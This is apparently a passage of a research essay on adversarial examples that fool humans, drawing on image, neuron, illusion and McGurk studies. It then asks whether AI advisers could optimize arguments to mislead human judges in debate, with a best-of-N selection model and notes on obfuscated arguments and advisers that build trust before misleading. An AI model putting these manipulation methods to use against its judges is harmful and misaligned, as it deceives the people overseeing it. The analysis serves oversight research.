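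The size of a perturbation only partly explains its effect on people. The largest perturbations in the paired experiments could change a picture almost as much in total as the nine-way ones, yet people made relatively few errors when they saw those pictures one at a time. The cleanest comparison is within the nine-way experiment, where perturbations made with the ordinary and the adversarially trained network were applied to the same photographs under the same limit. Although the perturbations differed only in direction, just those made with the adversarially trained network steered people's choices.

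Gaziv and colleagues also tried blending in a photograph of the target animal. Blends within a limit of 30, which is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs, left people's choices at their baseline. For the same amount of change to the image, the trained network's alterations were much more effective at suggesting the target animal.

### Fooled, or looking at a different picture?

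"Cat" may not be a wrong answer for these pictures. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte point out in *Controversial stimuli* (2019) that when large changes are allowed, a person and a network may agree about what the changed picture shows, in which case it has become a valid picture of something else.

Several results suggest that the perturbations partly work by changing what the picture shows. When Gaziv and colleagues started from random noise instead of a photograph, people chose the target 70 percent of the time. The noise contained no animal to misidentify, so the perturbation must have added some recognizable content, although the researchers found the resulting images unconvincing for some categories. The viewing times also suggest a real change in the picture's content, because a longer look should reduce hasty mistakes but not the effect of such a change.

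Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) report a similar case in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*. They blended faint human faces into noise patterns, and at the strongest setting people answered "face" 94 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that a face superimposed on noise can still look like a face. If so, "face" is a reasonable answer, and the people who gave it were not necessarily fooled.

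On the other hand, the photograph began as a picture of a dog, and it would mislead anyone who took it as evidence of what was in front of the camera. But a skilled retoucher can mislead people in the same way without exposing any flaw in their eyesight. Participants also couldn't use the nine buttons to answer "a dog that someone has edited to look like a cat", which may be what some of them saw.

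The experiment is strong evidence that small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can alter what most people report seeing. It is much weaker evidence that people who get a good look at a picture are wrong about it, because there is no independent standard for what an altered picture shows.

### Designed images and monkey neurons

Researchers can also test a surrogate against recordings from neurons, which don't depend on the answers a task offers. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, attacked visual neurons in monkeys and found them about as susceptible to perturbations as adversarially trained networks. This finding helped motivate the nine-way experiment. If neurons are no more robust than those networks, which still have many weak points, people may have undiscovered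 weak points too.

Researchers can also target particular neurons. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded from about ten sites at a time in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that recognizes objects. Overnight they fitted a network to the recordings and used it to perturb new photographs, which they showed to the same monkey the next day. One site normally fired between 54 and 294 times a second, depending on the photograph. Perturbed versions that looked almost unchanged raised its average to 514, while the firing rates of neighbouring sites hardly changed. The network overestimated the size of the effects. The experiment measured only neural activity, so we can't tell from it what the monkeys thought they saw.

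The most useful result for choosing a surrogate comes from *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The team fitted an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one to the same neurons in two monkeys. Both networks predicted responses to natural photographs about equally well. The team then used each network to make series of pictures meant to raise or lower a neuron's firing in even steps. The correlation between intended and actual firing was 0.86 for the adversarially trained network and 0.47 for the ordinary one in one monkey, and 0.71 and 0.31 in the other.

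Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain with a linear model how good prediction can go with poor control. Suppose a neuron's response is $w^* \cdot x$, where $x$ lists the features of a picture, and the fitted model uses slightly wrong weights, $w = w^* + e$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of those features across natural pictures, the average squared error in prediction is

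$$e^\top \Sigma\, e .$$

This stays small as long as the errors fall on features that hardly vary among natural pictures, such as very fine detail. A designed picture, however, moves some distance $s$ in the direction of $w$ itself, and the real neuron's response then changes by

$$s \,\lVert w^* \rVert \cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $w^*$. Errors that cost almost nothing in prediction can make this angle large. The search then spends most of its change on fine detail that the neuron ignores.

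Fitting a surrogate to recorded neurons can also bring it closer to a brain, as adversarial training does. Yuan and colleagues fitted an ordinary network to 22 face-selective neurons in one monkey, then used it to alter human faces so that they would look like monkey faces. People saw each result for at least a second. With the largest alterations, they answered "monkey" 64 percent of the time for the best version of the method. Images tuned on a group of 14 ordinary networks were generally ineffective. When the team turned monkey faces into human ones, though, plain blending worked better than the fitted network, so the advantage depends on the task.

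From the same experiment, Yuan and colleagues estimate that fooling people half the time takes over 100 times more change to an image than fooling networks. They measure change by the mean squared difference between pixel values, which exaggerates the gap. For human faces altered towards monkeys, the thresholds were 750 for people and 2.1 for networks. Taking square roots gives typical pixel shifts of about 27 and 1.4 out of 255, a ratio of about 19. Even that ratio is probably too high, because the search could optimize much more easily against a network than against a person.

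### Guessing the machine's label

Before the nine-way experiment, psychologists had debated how much people and ordinary networks have in common, using pictures that nobody had tuned for people. Many were "fooling images", patterns that look like nothing in particular but that a network confidently labels as a familiar object.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told participants that a machine had labelled each picture and asked them to guess the machine's label. Given the machine's label and one random alternative for each of 48 fooling images, participants picked the machine's label 74 percent of the time, and 98 percent of them did better than chance. When all 48 labels were on the screen, 88 percent of participants still beat chance. When participants were simply asked what the picture showed, 90 percent did. Zhou and Firestone found similar results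 for altered digits, textured 3D objects and patterns that looked like television static.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these data and objected to how agreement was measured. Chance with 48 labels is one match in 48 pictures, so a participant with two matches counted as agreeing with the machine. By that standard, about 45 percent of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing. Average agreement was about 10 percent, compared with 2 percent by chance, and none of the 335 participants matched the machine on even half the pictures. A few pictures accounted for much of the agreement, including one labelled "chain-link fence" that resembles a chain-link fence.

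Dujmović and colleagues then ran an experiment in which the alternative labels also fitted the picture's visible features. For example, a network had classified a glowing orange curve as a volcano, so participants chose between volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp. Participants agreed with the network 28.5 percent of the time, compared with 49.8 percent when the alternatives were random. Chance was 25 percent. The network was over 99 percent confident with all 1,000 labels available. In another experiment, the researchers generated new static-like patterns, and agreement was no better than chance.

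Dujmović and colleagues tested people on patterns that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. With closely competing labels, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance. Ordinary networks can share quirks that people don't have, so tuning a picture to fool more of them doesn't guarantee that it will fool a person.

The two sets of results fit together fairly well. Dujmović and colleagues picked the competing labels by eye to match the picture's colours and shapes, which removed the cues that people could use. The drop to near chance therefore suggests that people and ordinary networks mainly share coarse cues. Zhou and Firestone doubt that their participants truly recognized most of the objects, and compare the pictures to a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one. Guessing that a machine will label a pattern "volcano" is different from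 mistaking the pattern for a volcano, so neither set of results shows people being fooled.

### Pictures on which good networks disagree

Adversarially trained networks might still share much more with people than ordinary ones do. Controversial stimuli, which Golan and colleagues introduced, offer a severe test. Instead of attacking one network, the search looks for a picture $x$ that network $A$ confidently assigns to one class, $y_a$, and network $B$ to another, $y_b$. In its simplest form, it maximizes

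$$\min\{\, P_A(y_a \mid x),\; P_B(y_b \mid x) \,\}.$$

The score is high only if both networks are confident. Since they disagree, at least one of them must differ from people, however people classify the image. The method therefore doesn't need a true label, which avoids the problem with the altered dog.

Golan and colleagues applied this method to handwritten digits. When two ordinary networks disagreed about a picture, it was usually meaningless to people. When one of the two had been adversarially trained with an L2 limit, the picture often showed traces of a digit, and people tended to classify it as that network did. The network that best matched people's judgments was one that learns what each digit looks like, rather than only how to tell digits apart.

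Reznik and colleagues extended the test to photograph-like images and to four of the strongest adversarially trained networks. They searched through the inputs of an image generator instead of changing pixels directly, so every image contained something like an object. They made 1,008 images to which two networks gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty participants chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten of them judged each image.

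Each network's choices matched people's 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time in trials that tested it and one other network. By comparison, the majority answer of the other participants matched an individual's choice 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the networks matched it only about half the time.

The design explains part of this. The two networks in each trial always gave opposite answers, and the participant had to choose one of them, so exactly one network matched the participant's choice. The average across the four networks therefore had to be about 50 percent, but one network could still have done much better than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored 85.5 to 87.9 percent, far higher than any network scored with real participants.

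Testing networks on images they were not used to make gives a fairer estimate of how they differ from people. The four networks agreed with participants 64.6 to 72.0 percent of the time on images made with the other networks. Seventeen more adversarially trained networks averaged 67.3 percent, while pairs of participants agreed 81.3 percent of the time. Agreement on everyday photographs would be higher, because the search had picked these images to be difficult. Among the 17, the networks that best resisted attacks were no closer to people than the rest.

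Two other methods also show limits to how closely networks match human or monkey vision. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) compared how strongly activity in monkey brains and in networks favoured one category over another for each image. The correlation between two monkeys was about 0.57, but between monkeys and ordinary networks it averaged 0.29, and adversarial training did not raise it. In *Stretching beyond the obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) looked for images that a network treated as the same object despite large changes. When the network was adversarially trained, people recognized these images much less well if the changes affected its deeper layers.

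This seems to conflict with the nine-way experiment. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training directly constrains a network's answers only near natural photographs. This is probably part of the explanation, but the most effective perturbations in the nine-way experiment were ten times as large as the limit used in training, and they still worked on people. The type of training may also matter. The networks in the 2026 study were trained to resist perturbations with a limit on the change to each pixel. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations made with such networks steer people's answers much less effectively than those made with networks trained with an L2 limit. Nobody has yet run the 1,008-image test with networks trained with an L2 limit.

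### What a surrogate has to share with people

A surrogate can classify many pictures differently than people do and still guide an attack on them, as long as it responds to some of the same changes around the picture that the attacker starts from. The formula for neurons gives a rough idea of how much overlap is enough, at least for small changes. A perturbation's effect on a person depends on its size, the person's sensitivity, and the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's preferred direction and the person's. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 1/388. A surrogate with a cosine of only 0.1 would therefore guide a perturbation that works almost 40 times as well as random noise of the same size.

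Accurate prediction on ordinary inputs does not establish this overlap, as the monkey experiments with two versions of ResNet-50 showed. The same is true of surrogates trained on records of people's choices. A surrogate may predict those choices well because the records never included the unusual inputs that an optimizer would find. The only reliable check is to build inputs with the surrogate and test them on people.

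A search can find only the human weaknesses that the surrogate shares, so Gaziv and colleagues treat their figures of 90 and 60 percent as lower bounds on how much changes of that size could shift people's judgments.

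## Illusions, and how common they are in ordinary input

People knew that their perception makes systematic errors long before anyone could use a neural network to optimize an image. Many of these errors, called illusions, are easier to interpret than responses to altered photographs because anyone can check the viewer's answer against a fact, such as the measured length of a line.

### Three illusions and how they work

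The German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer devised the best-known example in 1889. Two lines have the same length, but the one with fins that spread outwards from its ends looks longer than the one with fins that fold back along the line, like arrowheads. When Segall, Campbell and Herskovits measured the effect in 16 groups of people in 1963, the groups' average errors ranged from 1.4 to 20.3 percent of the line's length.

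Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Richard Gregory proposed that outward fins resemble the far corner of a room and inward fins the near corner of a box. If a line takes up a small angle $\theta$ in the field of view at a distance $d$, its real length is roughly

$$\text{length} \approx d\,\theta ,$$

so when two lines take up the same angle, the farther one must be longer. The visual system corrects for distance automatically, which is why people don't seem to shrink as they walk away. On Gregory's account, the same correction stretches a line on flat paper. A rival theory is that the visual system locates the end of a line by pooling signals from everything nearby, so the fins drag the apparent end towards themselves. Both theories trace the error to a process that usually helps.

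The McGurk effect is an illusion of hearing. When the sound "ba" accompanies a video of someone saying "ga", many people hear "da". The lips close for "ba" but not for "ga" or "da", so "da" is a compromise between the sound and the face. Magnotti, Basu Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *The McGurk effect is similar in native Mandarin Chinese and American English speakers*, favour a model in which people weight hearing and sight by their reliability. In its simplest form, if hearing suggests $s_A$ with variance $\sigma_A^2$ and sight suggests $s_V$ with variance $\sigma_V^2$, the combined estimate is

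$$\hat{s} = \frac{s_A/\sigma_A^2 + s_V/\sigma_V^2}{1/\sigma_A^2 + 1/\sigma_V^2} .$$

The model predicts that listeners rely more on the speaker's face when the sound is noisier. Accordingly, adding noise to the sound strengthens the illusion, and people with cochlear implants are more susceptible to it. Combining the voice and the face makes sense in conversation, where both belong to the same person, but it causes errors when someone has dubbed the video.

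A photograph posted online in February 2015 divided its viewers instead of misleading them all in the same way. Some saw a white and gold dress, others a blue and black one. The dress was in fact blue and black. The light that reaches a camera from a piece of cloth depends on both the light falling on it and the fraction that the cloth reflects. At each wavelength $\lambda$,

$$\text{light received}(\lambda) = \text{illumination}(\lambda) \times \text{reflectance}(\lambda) .$$

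The light reaching the eye from a surface is the product of the illumination and the surface's reflectance, so a viewer has to infer the reflectance to judge the surface's color. *Blue-Black or White-Gold?* sets out the usual explanation for why people disagree about the colors of a dress in a well-known photograph. People whose visual systems treat the lighting as bluish discount the blue and see white and gold, while those whose visual systems treat it as yellowish see blue and black.

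Hesslinger and Carbon (2016), in *#TheDress*, tested whether people see the dress's colors differently because they interpret its lighting differently. They compared 24 people from each of the two groups. When they scrambled the photograph so that it gave less information about the lighting, the difference between the groups shrank. This supports the explanation but doesn't show why people interpret the same lighting differently. *Explaining #theShoe based on the optimal color hypothesis* lists proposed reasons, including differences in pupil size and in the pigment of the retina.

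### Knowing the truth and still seeing the error

The Müller-Lyer lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans* (Sinapayen and Watanabe, 2021) includes this persistence in its definition of an illusion. *Visual Influences on Auditory Behavioral, Neural, and Perceptual Processes* reports that the discoverers of the McGurk effect found it did not fade with repetition, even when people knew that the sound and the face did not match.

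The brief-display experiment judged errors against what people see with unlimited viewing time. That standard would not expose the error in the Müller-Lyer illusion, because someone can look at the two equal lines for hours and still see one as longer.

People don't have to believe an illusion, though. They can measure the lines with a ruler, close their eyes while listening, or look at the dress in better light. A judge can run similar checks, but only if the judge suspects an error and has a second method that doesn't share it. Someone who has never heard of the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, has little reason to measure the lines.

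People also differ greatly in what they perceive. Magnotti and colleagues played nine McGurk clips to 307 people in China and the United States. Some participants never perceived the illusion and others always did. The weakest clip produced it on 14 percent of trials and the strongest on 83 percent, and the same woman had recorded both the weakest clip and the second strongest. Nationality explained only 0.2 percent of the variation. Earlier work had found that a person's susceptibility stays much the same for a year or more. *What accounts for individual differences in susceptibility to the McGurk effect?* (Brown, Hedayati and colleagues, 2018) linked susceptibility to a fine-grained lipreading skill. Training may matter for visual illusions, since *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* (Wincza, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) found that experts in reading medical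 images were less susceptible.

Differences in how people see illusions could help or hurt a panel of judges. Judges looking at the dress would disagree about its colors and realize that something was wrong, but they would probably agree on the wrong answer about the Müller-Lyer lines. Stable differences also give an attacker a reason to study a particular judge.

### How many ordinary words can become illusions

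In *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, Guan and Valiant (2019) estimated how much everyday speech someone could distort with the McGurk effect. They first dubbed one speaker's consonants and vowels over mouth movements for other sounds, and ten people reported what they heard. Vowels were hard to disrupt, but mismatched mouth movements could change ten consonants. For example, "b" dubbed over lips saying "w" could sound like "v", "f" or "p".

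Guan and Valiant then drew 200 different words at random from the 10,000 most common words in a large collection of novels, giving frequent words a higher chance. Of these, 147 contained a susceptible consonant. For each of the 147, they kept the audio and replaced the video with one of the speaker mouthing an altered version of the word. Twenty new participants watched the videos for half of the words and heard only the audio for the other half. They could play each clip up to three times.

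Participants misheard 10.0 percent of the tested words from sound alone and 24.8 percent with the misleading video. For 17 percent of the original 200 words, the video raised the error rate by more than 30 percentage points. If the 53 untested words are counted as unaffected, the average rise across all 200 words is about 11 points.

The effect also occurred in sentences, where context might have helped listeners. Guan and Valiant altered 32 short sentences from *Little Women* that they expected to be susceptible, then showed 1,306 people online six clips each, playing each clip once. The error rate rose from 13.4 percent with the original video to 32.8 percent with the misleading one. One person heard "I can't bear saints" as "I can't wear skates". Even people who heard the altered sentences correctly were less sure of their answers, so a wary listener might notice that something was wrong.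 The share of all sentences that are susceptible is less clear, because Guan and Valiant give the size of their random sample as 300 in one place and 200 in another. The error rate rose by more than 10 points for 23 sentences, which is either 8 or 12 percent of the sample.

Guan and Valiant call their estimate a lower bound, because they used one speaker, one known effect and dubs designed by hand. But other features of the method could make the figures too high. The word test compared the misleading video with no video at all, so it can't separate the effect of a mismatched face from that of watching any face. The sentence test avoids this problem. Only about ten people judged each version of a word, so the rates for single words are rough, and chance probably put some words over the 30-point line.

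The test also counted any wrong answer as an error, including nonsense such as "serbes ye right shine by rhine". Garbling a message is much easier than making people hear a different one the attacker chose, and Guan and Valiant did not measure how often an attacker could do the second. They accept that their clips are not strict counterparts of adversarial examples for machines. The sound is unchanged, but a voice paired with the wrong mouth movements is unlike anything people normally encounter.

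A simple formula predicted which words would work, using only which of the ten consonants a word contained and whether each came at the start, middle or end. For words not used to fit the formula, the correlation between predicted and observed effects was 0.57. Where the formula predicted that errors would rise by more than 30 points, they rose by 50 on average. An attacker could therefore use the formula as a surrogate model to choose promising words.

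Guan and Valiant also looked for sounds that divide listeners, like a 2018 recording that about half of people hear as "Laurel" and half as "Yanny". From 5,000 words spoken by a synthetic voice, they picked the 50 whose mix of high and low frequencies best matched that recording, then chose the best five by ear. All five divided a group of 15 listeners. For example, five people heard a slowed clip of "worlds" as "worlds", four heard something like "yikes", and six heard "nights" or "lights". Guan and Valiant thought most words were unlikely to divide listeners this way.

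### Searching for illusions by computer

Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022) automated the search for illusions in *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images using predictive deep neural networks*, using a network trained to predict the next frame of a video. They gave it the same still picture over and over. The correct prediction is that nothing moves, so any predicted motion marks a possible illusion.

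From 1,200 ordinary photographs and paintings, the researchers picked one photograph and one painting in which the network predicted unusually large motion in a small patch. Neither picture seems to move, but when the researchers repeated each patch 20 times around a ring, all five observers, two of whom were authors, saw the rings slowly turn. The network predicted the direction correctly for one ring and wrongly for the other. Ordinary pictures may therefore contain patches that can be used to make illusions, even if the pictures themselves mislead nobody.

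Sinapayen and Watanabe used the same type of network to create patterns from scratch. Their program randomly changed a set of patterns, kept those with the highest scores, and repeated the process. Scoring patterns only by the size of the predicted motion produced images that did not seem to move, so the researchers adjusted the score by trial and error until it also rewarded features common in known illusions.

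In March 2025, 293 people viewed ten images. Most saw some motion in the black-and-white patterns designed to appear to rotate, but most saw none in the coloured ones. All were far weaker than Rotating Snakes, a famous illusion designed by a person. This may be partly due to the surrogate, a predictive coding network. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, trained this type of network from different random starting points and found that the copies responded inconsistently to Rotating Snakes. None predicted motion in grey versions of the pattern, although people see those versions move.

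In *The Art of Deception* (2024), Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues studied brightness and colour illusions using a diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. When they ran the process backwards on known illusions, identical patches came to differ in brightness or colour in the same direction as people perceive them to. To make new illusions, they fixed identical patches in place and used the model to generate a scene around them. At each step, they used gradients to push the model's internal values for the patches towards different targets, and added a second term to keep the patches from looking out of place.

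Fifteen observers judged whether the two patches in each picture were the same. They called them different in 64 percent of cases for the 40 tuned pictures and 13 percent for 40 untuned controls. The tuned pictures are closer to adversarial examples for people than most altered photographs are, because the search ran on a surrogate and the resulting pictures misled people into calling physically identical patches different. But the sample was small, and the pictures were new instances of a kind of contrast illusion that scientists had described in the nineteenth century.

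Computers can also tailor images so that particular people disagree about what they show. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated about 20,000 ambiguous handwritten digits and collected 116,715 judgments from 246 people (*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*). They then tested 18 people in the laboratory, trained a network on each person's answers to about 500 digits, and used pairs of these networks to make digits that one person should read as, say, a 3 and the other as a 7.

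The tailored digits split the pair between the two intended readings only about 3 percentage points more often than the untailored ones did. When the pair split, the split went in the intended direction about 12 points more often. These gains are modest, and an ambiguous digit has no correct reading, so neither answer is an error. Still, the gains show that a few hundred answers are enough to learn something about how one person's perception differs from another's.

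### Errors that nobody has found

Illusions show that careful people with plenty of time can make systematic errors about questions with a settled answer. They are a poor guide to how many other such errors exist, because people discover an illusion only when two methods disagree, such as judging by eye and measuring with a ruler. Sinapayen and Watanabe's definition requires that the observer be able to recognize the error through other senses. If every available method shared an error, people would keep believing something false, and nobody would list it as an illusion. Known illusions are therefore mostly errors that a judge could correct, but we can't assume the same of undiscovered errors.

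Counting the known illusions doesn't help much in estimating how common illusions are. A random sample could be used to estimate how many remain undiscovered, but nobody has sampled illusions at random. Vision scientists mostly vary patterns that already work. Guan and Valiant randomly sampled words, but only to estimate how many are susceptible to the McGurk effect, which psychologists had known about since 1976.

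People keep finding new illusions. *A New Way to Discover Optical Illusions* (If Anyone Builds It), an online supplement to a book about the risks of AI, argues that a better understanding of vision lets people build illusions they could once have found only by luck. One of its examples is a pattern from 2022 that resembles an expanding black hole and makes viewers' pupils widen, as if they were about to enter a dark space. Such cases are good evidence that the catalogue of known illusions was incomplete fifty years ago, and it probably still is. They are weaker evidence that entirely different kinds of error remain undiscovered, since several of the examples extend effects scientists already knew.

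The computer searches also covered only familiar kinds of illusion. Sinapayen and Watanabe's program repeatedly rediscovered two illusions that people had already designed. People may have found most of what works in that style, but the program could only draw concentric rings of repeating patterns, a layout similar to that of Rotating Snakes.

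## What the image results imply about arguments

One co-author of the image studies worries about more than pictures. In a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein named targeted manipulation as a leading personal fear about AI, and imagined video, audio and text generated live for one particular brain. The inference from pictures to arguments runs roughly as follows:

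1. People share some errors with models.
2. An optimizer can find those errors by searching a model.
3. People's judgment of arguments contains errors of the same kind.
4. Therefore an optimizer can find arguments that exploit them.

The image results imply that a search could find misleading arguments only if there is also a model that shares people's errors about arguments. A model of human vision can't be used for that search.

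### What the images support

The image experiments support the claim that people share errors with models, although the clear mistakes came mostly from hurried viewers. The experiments more firmly support the claim that searching a model is enough to find inputs that influence people, since people took no part in the search and the pictures still influenced them.

The experiments do not show whether people's judgment of arguments has similar weak points. People recognize a cat in a fraction of a second and cannot list the steps, whereas they can write down and check some of the steps in weighing an argument. The experiments also do not show that any model shares people's errors about arguments. The monkey recordings suggest that a language model could predict which ordinary arguments people accept and still be a poor guide to the strange ones that an optimizer would find.

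In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give a more general reason to expect such errors. They point out that camouflage and disguises fool people too, and treat adversarial examples as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once someone optimizes for it. A judge's approval is such a measure, but the law doesn't specify how much optimization makes it misleading.

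### Does every imperfect judge have weak points?

A theorem might seem to settle the matter without any experiments on people. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that a classifier that makes errors on noisy pictures must also have adversarial examples close to those pictures. Take a picture and shift every pixel value by a random, normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. Assume that this never changes the correct label, and let $\mu$ be the share of noisy versions that the classifier gets wrong. If $\mu$ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy versions lie within an L2 distance of

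$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

of a picture that the classifier gets wrong, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

This is because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a region that contains even 1 percent of the noisy pictures must lie close to most of the others. For example, if a thumbnail has 3,072 values on a scale from 0 to 1, and noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ produces errors 1 percent of the time, a typical noisy version lies 5.54 from the original, but half of the noisy versions lie within 0.23 of an error.

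This guarantee applies only to noisy pictures. The same distance applies to the clean original if the boundary between right and wrong answers is nearly flat. Ford and colleagues found this to be roughly true of the networks they tested.

Veerabadran and colleagues read the theorem as covering any classifier, "human or machine", and conclude that adversarial examples for people may be inevitable, though not necessarily the same ones as for networks. However, the theorem assumes that the picture alone determines whether the classifier errs. Suppose someone misnames one in a thousand noisy versions of a full-size photograph, again with $\sigma = 0.1$. If the pixels alone determined which versions they misnamed, half of the versions would be within a fifth of a step per pixel value of an error, which is a tenth of the smallest perturbation in the paired experiments. But if the person errs because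 their attention lapses now and then, there may be no picture that they reliably misread, and the theorem does not apply to them.

The way natural photographs are distributed may also explain people's apparent robustness. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) note that earlier impossibility results assume ordinary inputs are spread widely over the space of possible inputs. They prove that a robust classifier can exist if each category occupies its own small region and the regions are far enough apart, and they suggest that natural photographs may be concentrated in this way.

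*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) has the closest result for text. If an input has $n$ separate parts and a classifier errs on, say, 1 percent of inputs, an attacker can usually cause an error by changing some multiple of $\sqrt{n}$ parts. For a text of 900 words, that means changing some multiple of 30 words. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) shows that an efficient algorithm can find such changes.

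Both results require the parts of an input to vary independently, and words in a sentence don't. The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much an argument has changed, since deleting "not" can make a true statement false. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019), which extends this line of work, states that its attacks don't rule out robust classifiers for images or voice. So the theory makes it more plausible that human judgment has weak points, but doesn't prove that it does.

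### How arguments differ from pictures

Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so an optimizer can use gradients to find which way to move each one. Text has no intermediate values between words like "safe" and "unsafe", so to improve an argument, an optimizer mostly has to write whole versions and compare them, which is slower. This helps the judge only somewhat, because language models can write many fluent versions with little compute.

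The optimizer gains more from having no limit on how much it can change. Gilmer and colleagues describe five levels of freedom for an attacker. The strictest allows only changes that nobody could detect. The next four allow any change that preserves the content, any input that doesn't look suspicious, any input that contains some required content, and any input at all. Most image experiments on people stayed near the strict end. Debate is near the free end, because a debater has to defend a particular answer but can choose the facts, their order and the tone. A word limit hardly restricts what an argument contains. So if people resist faint changes to images, that is only weak evidence that they would resist freely written text.

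Viewers in the brief-display experiment saw each picture for 63 milliseconds, while a judge may have minutes or days to reread an argument and look things up. The extra time should help the judge, but the evidence that time helps reasoning is mixed. People are prone to belief bias, judging an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion instead of by its logic. Irving and colleagues cite two studies in which time pressure influenced this bias and one in which it didn't.

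People also don't always use the time they have. *Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) reviews research showing that people check AI advice more carefully when mistakes are costly, and less carefully under a deadline or after a run of good advice. In a simulation by Fan and colleagues, a few well-timed attacks could do more damage than frequent ones. An adviser could therefore be accurate for a while and mislead the judge later. Of the 9,275 papers on adversarial examples that Fan and colleagues screened, only 9 dealt seriously with human factors.

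The photographs came with labels, so experimenters could check people's answers. Disputed claims have no such labels, and this hurts the judge more than the optimizer, because the judge needs to know the truth to discover mistakes and learn from them, while the optimizer only needs to know what the judge finds convincing. Unlike participants in a forced-choice experiment, however, judges can protect themselves by leaving a question open.

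In a debate, unlike in the image experiments, an opponent has a reason to expose any trick before the judge decides. This could help the judge more than anything else, but the opponent has to explain the trick in terms the judge understands. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one way this can fail. An obfuscated argument is so long and complicated that the opponent can't efficiently find the false step.

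### Choosing the best of many arguments

A simple model shows how much the opponent matters. Suppose a judge scores each argument as its merit plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and arguments for the true answer have 2 more points of merit than arguments for the false one. If each side submits one argument, the true side wins 92 percent of the time.

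Now suppose the false side writes $N$ arguments and submits the one that the judge will overrate most. On average its score rises by the expected largest of $N$ errors,

$$E_N = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(e_1, \dots, e_N)\right].$$

The true side's average lead falls from 2 to $2 - E_N$. If both sides choose from $N$ arguments, the lead stays at $(2 + E_N) - E_N = 2$.

| Arguments written ($N$) | Expected largest error ($E_N$) | True side's average lead if only the false side selects | How often the true side then wins | How often it wins if both sides select |
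|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 92% | 92% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 66% | 99% |
| 30 | 2.0 | 0 | 49% | over 99% |
| 100 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 32% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | −1.2 | 12% | over 99% |

The false side wins as often as the true side once it can choose from about 30 candidate arguments. This requires no insight into psychology, and it doesn't make the false side's best argument any sounder. When both sides choose from the same number of candidates, the true side wins even more often than it did with one argument each, because the largest of many errors varies less than a single error and the false side therefore wins by luck less often.

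The calculation assumes that the false side knows exactly how the judge will err. In practice it would have to rely on a surrogate for the judge. If the correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the judge's actual errors is $r$, the gain shrinks to $r E_N$. With $r = 0.5$, the false side needs nearly 20,000 candidates instead of 30 to catch up.

The normal distribution may understate the danger, because it makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose the judge overrates one argument in a million by 10 points. Someone who wrote 1,000 arguments at random would have a 0.1 percent chance of finding one. A directed search might find one much sooner, just as searches that use gradients find images that fool networks much sooner than random search does.

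Selection does the most harm when a judge hears only one adviser. Suppose the adviser is equally likely to argue for the true or the false answer, and the judge accepts any argument that scores above 1, halfway between the two levels of merit. The judge is right 84 percent of the time if the adviser has only one argument, but 59 percent if the adviser submits the best of 10. With the best of 30, the judge accepts nearly every argument and is right only 50 percent of the time. A judge who knew about the selection in that last case could raise the threshold to 3 and be right about 98 percent of the time, but judges rarely know how hard an adviser has searched. If an opponent has searched equally hard, the judge can compare the two arguments fairly without knowing this.

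*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested selection directly. Language models argued about the answers to questions on short stories, which the judge, also a language model, couldn't read. To make the arguments more persuasive, the researchers sampled several versions of each (16 in the main comparison) and had another model pick the one the judge would probably prefer. The judge's accuracy fell as lone advisers became more persuasive and rose when debaters on both sides did, as the simple model predicts.

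### Whether falsehood has more room for exploits

Selecting equally protects the truth only if the judge's errors are equally large for both sides. Suppose instead that errors about false arguments have a standard deviation of $s$, while errors about true ones still have a standard deviation of 1. If both sides choose from $N$ arguments, the false side catches up when

$$(s - 1)\,E_N = 2 .$$

With $s = 2$, this again happens at about 30 candidates, even though the true side has searched just as hard. The result therefore depends on whether the false side has more room for exploits than the true side.

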